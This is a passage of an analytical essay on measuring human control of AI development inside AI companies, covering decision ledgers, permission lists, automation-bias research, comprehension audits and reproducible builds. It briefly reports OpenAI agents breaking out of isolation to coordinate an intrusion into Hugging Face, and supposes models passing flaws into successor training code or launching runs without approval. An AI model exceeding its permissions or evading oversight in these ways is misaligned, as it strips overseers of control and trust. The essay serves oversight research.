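That judge rated the quality of finished work, not who led it, so its errors can't be used to correct the 26%. But they are a reason to trust the index's direction more than its exact level. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because the judge's overestimates appeared only with the newest models.

People who haven't seen Claude's ratings could check the index by rating a random sample of the same tasks, using the underlying work records. A model from another company could rate the sample too. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which would make these checks possible. Whenever Anthropic changes the Claude model that rates the tasks, it should have the new model re-rate an old sample. If the new model puts February's AI-led share at 5% instead of under 1%, part of any rise reported after the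 switch would be due to the change of model.

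## Who makes the consequential decisions: a proposal to record them

Anthropic's index covers all kinds of research tasks, so Claude could lead 26% of the work without any part in deciding whether to release a model. A more direct way to measure control is to record who makes the *consequential decisions*, meaning the choices that shape what AI system a company builds or releases. Two of the fourteen metrics proposed by Chan, Padarath and colleagues would help: a survey of how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

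### The survey and the permission list

The survey would cover decisions such as setting research priorities, launching or scaling up training runs, dividing compute among teams and deploying models. For each decision, staff would tick every statement that applies:

- AI generated the options that people chose from.
- AI supplied analysis or data that informed the decision.
- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
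- People adopted AI's recommendations without significant changes.
- AI flagged a risk that changed the decision.

Staff would then rate how crucial AI's involvement was and describe how people oversaw it. A tick for AI involvement needs careful interpretation, because AI can also strengthen human control. For example, if an AI system warns that a safety test is flawed and the company delays a release in response, people have made a better-informed decision.

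Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate. Collecting answers is fairly easy, especially if a company adds the questions to the forms staff already complete when signing off on a training run. But the company first has to define which decisions count. The researchers consider the data highly sensitive because the answers would reveal strategy, and suggest that governments consider collecting them confidentially. Staff might also understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

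The permission list would cover actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each action, the company would record how much human approval an AI system normally needs, along with any notable exceptions. The feasibility of compiling this list is moderate to high, because a company that uses agents already has to set their permissions. The list's sensitivity is also moderate to high, because the details could expose security weaknesses.

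A permission list describes policy, which may differ from practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Agents can also exceed their permissions, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did when they coordinated to break into Hugging Face. Still, a clear list would help the people who give approval. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that people need to know which decisions are theirs to make, even when an AI confidently offers to make them.

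Chan, Padarath and colleagues would read these two metrics alongside others, because no single one is enough. For example, they would worry more about AI's growing role in high-stakes decisions if the AI's work also contained more defects.

### A ledger of ten decisions

Suppose a lab keeps a ledger of ten decisions in the development of one model. For each decision, the lab records who proposed the idea, analyzed it, recommended a choice and approved it. It also weights each decision by its stakes: 1 if a mistake would be easy to undo, 3 if it would be hard to undo, and 10 if the decision largely determines what the model can do, how it behaves or who can use it.

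| Decision | Proposed | Analyzed | Recommended | Approved | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model for week-long tasks | Person | Person | Person | Person | 10 |
| Remove duplicate documents from the data | AI | AI | AI | AI | 1 |
| Choose settings for small test runs | AI | AI | AI | AI | 1 |
| Divide compute among teams | Person | AI | AI | Person, with changes | 3 |
| Launch the main training run | AI | AI | AI | Person | 10 |
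| Restart the run after a crash | AI | AI | AI | Person | 1 |
| Change the training objective | AI | AI | AI | Person | 10 |
| Drop a slow safety test | AI | AI | AI | Person | 3 |
| Extend the run by a week | Person | AI | AI | Person | 3 |
| Release the model | Person | AI | Person | Person | 10 |

AI gave final approval to two of the ten decisions, so its share by approval is 20%. It made eight recommendations, and the lab adopted seven of them unchanged, so its share by that measure is 70%. To take the stakes into account, the lab can add up the weights of those seven decisions and divide by the total:

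*(1 + 1 + 10 + 1 + 10 + 3 + 3) ÷ 52 = 29 ÷ 52 = 56%*

Weighting the approvals instead gives 2 ÷ 52, or 4%. A spokesperson could truthfully say that AI decided 4% of what mattered, and a critic that the lab followed AI's recommendations 70% of the time.

The weights are also debatable. If the lab gave the decision to release the model a weight of 30, the 56% would fall to 40%. If it gave that weight to the change in the training objective instead, the figure would rise to 68%.

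AI's share of decisions depends just as much on what counts as a decision. If the lab also logged 20 small data-cleaning choices that AI approved by itself, AI's share of approvals would rise from 20% to 73%, even though the lab made the original ten decisions in the same way. A company that reports a decision share therefore needs to fix its list of decisions in advance. It also needs to publish separate figures for each column, since in this ledger AI proposed 6 decisions, analyzed 9 and approved 2.

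Real records show a similar gap between proposing and deciding. *Atria Dawn* (2026) examines the development of an AI model of the same name, using 769 task records from 56 participants along with the logs of their AI agents. Agents made 16.9% of the proposals about goals and 55.4% of those about methods, but only 6% to 9% of the final decisions. Most of these tasks were ordinary research work, so the figures don't show who decided the few questions with the highest stakes.

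An outside assessor could check the approval column against sign-off records, and the permission list against the settings that control what agents can access. Finding out who first had an idea is harder, although drafts and agent logs would help. Toner and colleagues suggest also measuring how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by AI, compared with those designed mainly by people. A company could not change this measure simply by adding signatures.

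### Is the AI's judgment any good?

Adopting AI's recommendations unchanged is more worrying if people would have chosen better themselves. The best evidence on this from inside an AI company is Anthropic's test at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. A Claude judge preferred Claude's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

That selection favors Claude. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

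How often Claude would win in everyday research depends on how often researchers take detours. If the two sets represented all research moments, and *p* were the share that are detours, then:

*Claude's overall win rate = 0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)*

If a fifth of moments were detours, Claude would win about 29% of the time. It would win half the time only if detours made up 68% of moments. The calculation is rough because many moments probably fall between a detour and a strong move, but it suggests that a researcher who adopted every suggestion from Claude would often replace a better idea with a worse one.

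The AI judge adds more uncertainty. Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check the judge for bias, and Claude's low win rate there shows that the judge did not always prefer Claude. A milder preference could still have raised both results. The judge also had information about what happened after the step that was taken, but had to estimate where the untried suggestion would have led.

Claude's improvement is better evidence than its exact score, because each model was tested on the same 129 moments. But the rise from 51% to 64% is only about 17 more wins. The experiment also tested judgment about the next step in an investigation, which is quite different from judging whether a model is safe to release.

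### When AI frames the options

The main objection to counting decisions is that a person may sign off on every one while AI determines the options. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems often begin to exercise authority before any final decision, when they help define what the decision is about. In its examples, they turn a person's need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability. Similarly, an AI system at an AI company could condense a new model's safety test results into one score, influencing which dangers count before an executive compares the score with a threshold.

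AI can also remove options before a person chooses. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) studies a system that does this. The person has full agency if the system keeps every possible action, and none if it keeps only the action it ranks highest. Between these extremes, a shorter list can help people choose better. Narrowing the options is therefore not always a loss, but "approved by a person" could apply whether the person chose among 40 possible experiments or was offered only one.

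Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, shows that people often don't notice when AI gives them bad advice or leaves something out. They could still keep control if they noticed these errors reliably.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did tasks modeled on flying an airliner. Some had an automated aid that announced events they needed to respond to, but it failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, even though they knew their gauges were always right and the aid was not.

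But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. An AI company could likewise make better decisions on average with AI advice but become worse at catching wrong advice. If the rare wrong advice is about a model's release, the better average may not make up for following it.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make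 such mistakes at work.

People can also resist advice too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 9.0% among the general public, but the cadets seemed just as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice.

The same problem occurs with chatbots. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants could consult an AI while answering reasoning questions. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that those who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong advice. Accuracy was about 46% without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong.

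The design of the approval process can also affect how well people oversee AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. They were less likely to correct wrong figures when doing so took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company could therefore weaken its oversight without changing who approves decisions, by letting executives accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written case to reject it.

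### Does accountability help?

Holding a named person responsible for each decision is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also found less bias among people who felt accountable. Nobody assigned that feeling at random, so these results may only reflect that careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

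A newer experiment with a simulated hiring system, reported in *Check the box!*, also suggests that formally assigning people responsibility for a decision does little to make them examine the data behind it. In one task, participants who learned that they were responsible for the decision clicked on detailed data an average of 14.5 times, compared with 12.5 in the control group. Those who learned that the system could make errors averaged 22 clicks.

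In Skitka's second experiment, adding a second crew member made no difference to students' errors. Neither did telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they still missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. A second signature on a training run may therefore add less protection than it appears to, especially if the second person is busy, as Skitka's co-pilots were with arithmetic problems they had to solve while watching the screen.

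Rewards and feedback seem to work better. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were far more likely to override wrong advice when they had incentives to be accurate and learned right away whether each answer was correct. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Executives at AI companies rarely get such feedback, because it may take months to discover that a training decision was a mistake, and it may never become clear what would have happened otherwise.

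"Accountability" may also cover several things with different effects. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) registered a trial that will separate three of them: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI.

Requiring people to give reasons is more promising. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students a mix of sound and flawed AI suggestions for improving their research proposals. Students who had to justify each choice in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while those who only had to choose accepted 65%. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at about the same rate. Many of the written reasons were shallow, so the requirement may have worked partly by slowing students down. A lab that added a "why" column to its decision ledger might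 improve its decisions as well as its records.

Reasons written by AI may have the opposite effect. In a study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals with no AI, with AI recommendations alone, or with recommendations and written explanations. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions. A persuasive AI-written memo could affect an executive in the same way, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues have good reason to include memo-writing in their survey.

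### Isn't this what staff have always done?

Executives have always relied on their staff's analysis. A chief executive who approves a budget rarely redoes the calculations, and staff usually decide which options the executive sees. If choosing among options prepared by others meant losing control, most executives would have lost it before they used AI.

Human advisers may even have more influence than AI. In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher reports from experiments that human expertise still affects people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise does. So influence alone can't explain why AI advice would threaten control when staff advice does not. But the researcher also found that people relied increasingly on AI tools that gave them direct answers.

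One difference is that staff often disagree. A safety team may object to a product team's plan, and an executive who hears both learns that there is a decision to make. Several copies of one model may not disagree in this way because AI agents can share blind spots, as *Atria Dawn* also warns.

In other ways, AI is easier to oversee than staff. A company can read an AI adviser's logs and test it on hundreds of past decisions, more than any chief of staff would have time for. So whether executives lose control when AI replaces their human advisers depends on whether they can still recognize bad advice.

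A company could measure this ability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends testing whether people catch AI errors together with whether they leave correct output alone. One simple score combines the two:

*discernment = share of sound advice accepted − share of flawed advice accepted*

Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. In the study by Tao and colleagues, students who only had to choose scored 16 points (81 − 65), while those who had to justify their choices scored 45 (86 − 41).

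To test whether executives scrutinize AI analysis as well as staff analysis, a company could occasionally give them flawed memos from both sources and reveal the flaws before anyone acted on them. Suppose executives accepted 90% of sound memos from either source, but 40% of flawed memos from staff and 80% of flawed memos from AI. Their discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, would be 50 points with staff and 10 with AI. The usual comparison of AI analysis with staff analysis would then fail at that company, even though the same executives signed every decision. If the two scores were equal, the comparison would be much stronger.

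This test would not reveal whether AI had left out a good option, because executives can judge only the memos they see. To check for omissions, the company could borrow a design from *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which some participants had to record their own judgment before they saw an AI's wrong assessment. Before a major decision, a few people could list the options and choose one without using AI. If AI's shortlist regularly left out their choice, and executives never asked for it, AI would be making much of the decision even though executives approved it.

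## Whether people understand what they approve: comprehension audits

Executives need to understand the work to recognize bad advice about it, just as engineers need to understand a program to judge a change to it. Companies could once assume that whoever wrote a piece of code understood it, and some measures of who knows a codebase are still based on who wrote it. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that this assumption no longer holds because of AI-written code, so such measures now have to measure comprehension directly.

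Bodkin and colleagues propose testing comprehension directly through *comprehension audits*. Auditors would pick a piece of AI research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it, at short notice and without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could.

### Output can rise while understanding falls

The worry predates AI coding tools. As Bodkin and colleagues recount, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because operators lose skills they no longer practice. They may then be poorly prepared to take over when the automation fails.

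Some OpenAI researchers describe something similar. Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and said researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. Roon said staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced. He said people were still reading the code "1-1.5 generations ago".

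The evidence from Anthropic is less direct. The employee who had "no idea what I've been up to anymore" described losing track of the work, which can happen to someone who still reads code. But the Claude Code team has moved most of its code reading to machines. In July, Boris Cherny wrote that Anthropic was pushing toward a stage where hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception". These remarks come from a few people who chose to speak publicly, so they don't show how common it is to leave code unread. Someone can also know a system's design well without reading its code.

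Experiments give better evidence that AI can cause people to understand less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Anthropic reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a slightly larger difference. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

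Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have been the ones who asked questions.

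Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found that participants wrote programs faster with AI but understood them less well. The 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chat. The experimenters then planted faults in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen. Writing took about 25 minutes by hand and 15 with AI. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written by hand, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. By this measure, their advantage over reading unfamiliar code was about 40% smaller when they had used AI than when they had written the code by hand.

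Saving ten minutes may be worth missing a few more faults in a website, but probably not in a training objective. Staff surveys might not detect a moderate loss of understanding. Participants' ratings of their own understanding predicted how quickly they found faults, but 18 of 33 gave both of their programs the same rating.

Coding agents, which edit the code directly, can have a larger effect. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small browser game, either with an agent or with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent group's games met more of the requirements, but these students did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to extend their games without the agent, they did slightly better than the chatbot group because they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues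 adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

Students who knew more about programming built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, novices' games were as good as experts', but the novices understood their games less, so a manager could not have told from the finished games alone which students understood them.

AI doesn't always reduce understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. So two companies with the same share of AI-written code could have very different levels of understanding, depending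 on whether their staff question the agents or just accept any code that passes the tests.

Developers often seem to accept AI-generated code that appears to work. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of developers, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Respondents to another survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), reported that when they worked with AI, they had less control over design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do.

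*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term *comprehension debt* for code that developers knowingly accept before they can explain or safely change it. One developer described keeping code because it ran, and added, "When you later want to refactor it, you have no way to begin."

### How much understanding is enough

Nobody understands every line of a large system, so any test of understanding needs a standard for how much is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, the minimum that a person in a given role must understand for their oversight to be meaningful. That person must be able to check more than whether an AI's output looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when the work should stop or go to someone else.

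Being good at one of these can't make up for being bad at another. If an engineer scored 90 out of 100 on both checking and rebuilding but 20 on knowing when to stop, the average of 67 would hide the problem. People can meet the threshold without doing the work by hand. Software engineers may forget syntax as long as they know what must always hold true in their system, how it can fail and why its designers made the main trade-offs.

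Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once people's understanding falls below the threshold. As long as the AI works, it makes up for what people have forgotten, so the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens and they have to work out what went wrong. This is plausible, but the experiments on programmers show moderate losses on small tasks, not a sudden collapse. Lin and colleagues also don't say where the threshold lies for any role.

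They recommend regularly testing people without AI, such as by having engineers diagnose planted bugs. If people fall short, the organization should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who does understand. But they don't specify who would run the tests at an AI company or what work would stop after a failed test. Comprehension audits are an attempt to fill in those details.

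### How an audit would work

Each audit covers a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes a company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a new training dataset. It may consist of many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much of it AI did. Bodkin and colleagues divide the process into six stages:

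1. Auditors who are already technical experts learn the company's systems and methods.
2. They follow the research as it happens and watch for upcoming releases and signs of inattention, such as a falling number of review comments per line.
3. They choose which contributions to audit, some at random and others because they are important or show signs of trouble.
4. They study a contribution without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice, question them for up to about 90 minutes and grade their understanding.
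5. The company closes any gaps that the auditors found or appeals to a review board.
6. The auditors and the board look for trends across audits, revise the grading standards and publish what they can without revealing secrets.

The meeting resembles a thesis defense. Participants may use AI to find and display files but not to analyze them or come up with answers. At least one person has to be able to explain each important aspect of the work, so nobody has to know everything. How well they must know it depends on the aspect:

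| Required understanding | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its choices |
| Familiar | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the trained model and the root causes of its behavior |

The lowest tier addresses the objection that nobody fully understands large neural networks. It requires staff to know only roughly as much about a model's inner workings as others in the industry do.

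A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examine. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in something less critical or if an expert has recently left. For an important system, the remaining staff would have about two months to relearn what that expert knew. A team fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of smaller ones in an important area.

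A failed audit halts development of the contribution and the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases. The halt lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap, and it stays in place during any appeal. Missing the deadline for the meeting brings the same restrictions. If a unit fails repeatedly, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and rolls back the affected releases.

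Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with invented cases. In one, a team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every pull request and all the automated tests pass. The team explains the design well. Then an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team lead wrongly answers that the program excludes it. The program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a model that never reached its safety test could get a typical safety score and rank first. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, so the team fails.

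In another case, an engineer got a strange benchmark result, ran the test again and reported only the second result. The engineer can't justify discarding the first, but knows what happened and sees the weakness in the reasoning when the auditors point it out. The team therefore passes and is advised to be more rigorous. The audit grades whether people understand their work, so a team can pass even after making a poor decision.

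### How many audits a company needs

Suppose a fraction *p* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, *n* audits in a row all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

*chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits would all pass only 0.75¹⁷, or 0.8%, of the time. They therefore find at least one failure with a probability of just over 99%. To find how many audits give a desired chance of detection *d*, solve for *n* and round up:

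*n = log(1 − d) ÷ log(1 − p)*

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A company that audited 17 contributions each quarter would almost certainly notice if people no longer understood 25% of its work, but it would have only a 58% chance of noticing a failure rate of 5%. Even if all 17 audits passed, the true rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. The number of failures also helps to estimate the rate, since on average about four of the 17 audits would fail at a rate of 25% and about one at a rate of 5%.

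The assumption of independence probably doesn't hold, because people on the same team share habits, tools and deadlines. In an extreme case, a quarter of a large company's teams fail every audit and the others never fail. If the auditors take all 17 contributions from one randomly chosen team, they have a 25% chance of finding a failure. If they spread the audits over four teams, the chance is 68%. It reaches the full 99% only if each contribution comes from a different team. Sampling across the company, as Bodkin and colleagues suggest, is therefore much better than examining a few teams closely.

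The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

Random audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they don't ensure that any particular contribution gets checked. If a lab makes 1,000 contributions a quarter and audits 17 at random, a given change to the training objective has a 1.7% chance of being audited. Auditors should examine changes like that every time.

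### Objections to the audits

No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, the 90 audits needed to reliably detect a 5% failure rate would take two people a year of full-time work. A large AI company could easily pay for that, but might struggle to find enough independent auditors with the expertise.

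If the pilot found no gaps, either staff understood their work or the auditors may have missed the gaps. To help tell which, the pilot could include teams that ought to fail. A few engineers who had never worked on a system could study it with AI for two days and then pose as the people responsible. If they passed, the audit would be too easy. The pilot should also include some work that people did mostly by hand, because people forget that work too. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants missed more than a tenth of the faults in programs they had written themselves in the same session.

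Teams might cram before an audit. Short notice makes this harder, and follow-up questions can expose rehearsed answers. Auditors also look for records showing that the team understood the work when they approved it. Cramming does help people understand the system they study, but the results would then exaggerate how well staff understand the work that the auditors didn't choose.

Bodkin and colleagues hope the prospect of an audit will lead staff to study their work more carefully all the time. They cite the flight simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which offers only weak support because making pilots accountable had no significant effect. The threat of a halted release may motivate people more than the experimenters' instructions did, but only a trial could show that.

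Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. A company's own auditors could face pressure when a release is due, and outside auditors may depend on the company for income or continued access. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a review board oversee the auditors, and would prefer laws that prevent companies from choosing their own auditors. In the pilot, two auditors would grade each team separately before comparing results, with a target of at least 90% agreement. High agreement would show that the grading standards are clear, but two auditors who both wanted to please the company would also agree. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators extensive access, but neither has committed to letting them test whether staff understand their work.

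Another objection is that engineers could be blamed for conditions their managers created. The proposal grades teams rather than individuals and bars companies from disciplining people or lowering their performance ratings over a failed audit, but colleagues will still know who held up the launch. Lin and colleagues argue that "accountability must track controllability". If a manager makes one engineer responsible for the work of 50 agents and allows no time to examine it, the manager should be accountable for what the engineer doesn't understand.

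Some people who understand their work will also explain it badly, especially if they are anxious or speaking a second language. Auditors can allow for this by giving them time and repeating their answers back to check the meaning. This makes them less likely to fail unfairly, but it may also help someone who is guessing.

### Is human understanding needed if AI review works?

If AI reviewers catch more faults than people do, making people understand the work could slow it down for little benefit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every step an agent takes. It recommends that people make decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is. AI can assist with this oversight, and people can relax the approval rules as agents prove reliable. Comprehension audits fit this approach because they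 don't require anyone to read every line or approve every action.

Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has proved that AI review is good enough by itself, so people should have to understand the work until someone makes a strong case that it is safe if they don't. That burden of proof is reasonable for work that could do great harm, though it leaves open how strong the case must be. Lin and colleagues add that more accurate AI does not remove the risk, because when failures are rare, people get less practice at dealing with them and are slower to notice that they have lost the ability.

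The objection is partly right about ordinary faults. When a flag was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found it far faster than an engineer would have. A company may reasonably prefer the quick repair, even if its engineers learn less from it.

The objection is much weaker when the question is whether to trust the AI itself. If people understand the software that monitors their agents only through the agents' explanations, they have no independent way to discover that an explanation is wrong. A company with few auditors should therefore audit its monitoring software, safety tests and training objectives first.

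### Understanding without power

People who understand a problem may still be unable to act on it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human approval is largely a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the authority and practical means to change the outcome. A comprehension audit mainly tests whether people can make sense of the evidence. A team that passes gains no new authority, although a failed audit does stop a release.

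Audit results could therefore stay excellent while control declined. For example, an engineer might be able to explain exactly why a new training objective is likely to reward a model for deceiving people, and the engineer's team would pass the audit. Executives could then launch the training run over the engineer's objections, or an agent could launch it because it no longer needs anyone's approval. To have informed control, the engineer would also need the power to block the change before it took effect or reverse it afterward.

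## Reproducing, reversing and vetoing changes: compilers, checked proofs and model training

People can check, block or undo a change they didn't write. For example, programs write nearly all the machine code that computers run. A *compiler* translates programmers' source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Measured in machine code, the share written by machines was close to 100% long before language models existed, but few people call this a loss of control.

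### Why people trust compilers

Programmers keep control because they keep a readable source. An engineer can change a program's behavior by editing the source and compiling it again, without touching the machine code. The translation is also predictable. The rules of a programming language define what each statement means, so people can show when a compiler has translated one incorrectly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems.

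People can also check the translation by repeating it. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is *reproducible* if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. People usually compare the copies' hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of a file changes. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from a software security foundation, explains that several outsiders can then agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as suspect. If five groups rebuild a program and get the same hash, but the official download has a different one, someone may have tampered with the official build server, even if the source code looks fine.

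Two people who compile the same code may get different output, because the compiler records the folder it ran in or because parts of the job finish in a different order each time. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) describes how the developers of the Go programming language removed ten such sources of variation. Since August 2023, Go's tools have produced identical output whatever type of computer they run on.

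Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, now vetoes packages that fail this check. In May 2026 its release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that new packages can't move toward the next release unless others can reproduce them, and neither can existing packages that stop being reproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that over 98% of packages, 23,728 of them, already passed. A follow-up message, Debian's *Re* (2026), allows maintainers to request exceptions. The rule applies whether a person or an AI wrote the package. Because the source code is public, outsiders can recompute the 98% figure.

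A reproducible build shows only that a program matches its source. If the source contains a security hole, everyone who rebuilds the program gets the same insecure program.

### When the compiler itself is suspect

A compiler is itself a program produced by a compiler. Someone could tamper with it so that it adds hidden instructions to the programs it compiles, including new copies of itself. People could then read all the source code without finding anything wrong. Rebuilding with the same compiler wouldn't help, because every copy would add the same instructions.

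Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* shows how a second compiler can expose the tampering. In the simplest case, the defender uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source describes, although its machine code differs from the suspect's because another compiler translated it. The defender then uses the new compiler to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source, the result matches the suspect bit for bit. An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers to escape detection, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack.

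A match does not prove that the compiler is harmless. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting code into the programs it compiled to report on their use. Wheeler's method would not normally detect this, because it only ensures that people can find out what a compiler does by reading its source.

AI development has a similar loop, since models now write code that helps train later models. A flawed model could write code that passes its flaw on to them. A model from another company could check that code, but this check would be much weaker than Wheeler's. Two models given the same request will almost always write different programs, so a difference between the programs is not a sign of tampering.

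### How coding agents differ from compilers

Unlike a compiler, a coding agent works from loose instructions. If a team deleted the code an agent wrote and kept only the instruction "make the training job recover from crashes", running the agent again would probably produce a different program.

The agent, however, writes ordinary source code, which people can read, edit and rebuild as before, so it has taken over the programmer's job, not the compiler's. The history of compilers shows that people can stay in control when machines write nearly everything, as long as they have a source they understand and a reliable way to check the rest.

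### A proof that nobody has to read

People can trust a machine's formal proof without reading it or redoing the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People's only mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

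The proof is 13 million lines long and would take about 450 eight-hour days to read at one line a second. But nobody has to read it to know that it is correct, because Lean's *kernel*, a small checking program, tests each step against fixed rules of logic. By contrast, when Andrew Wiles presented his proof of the theorem in 1993, mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked a question that exposed a gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

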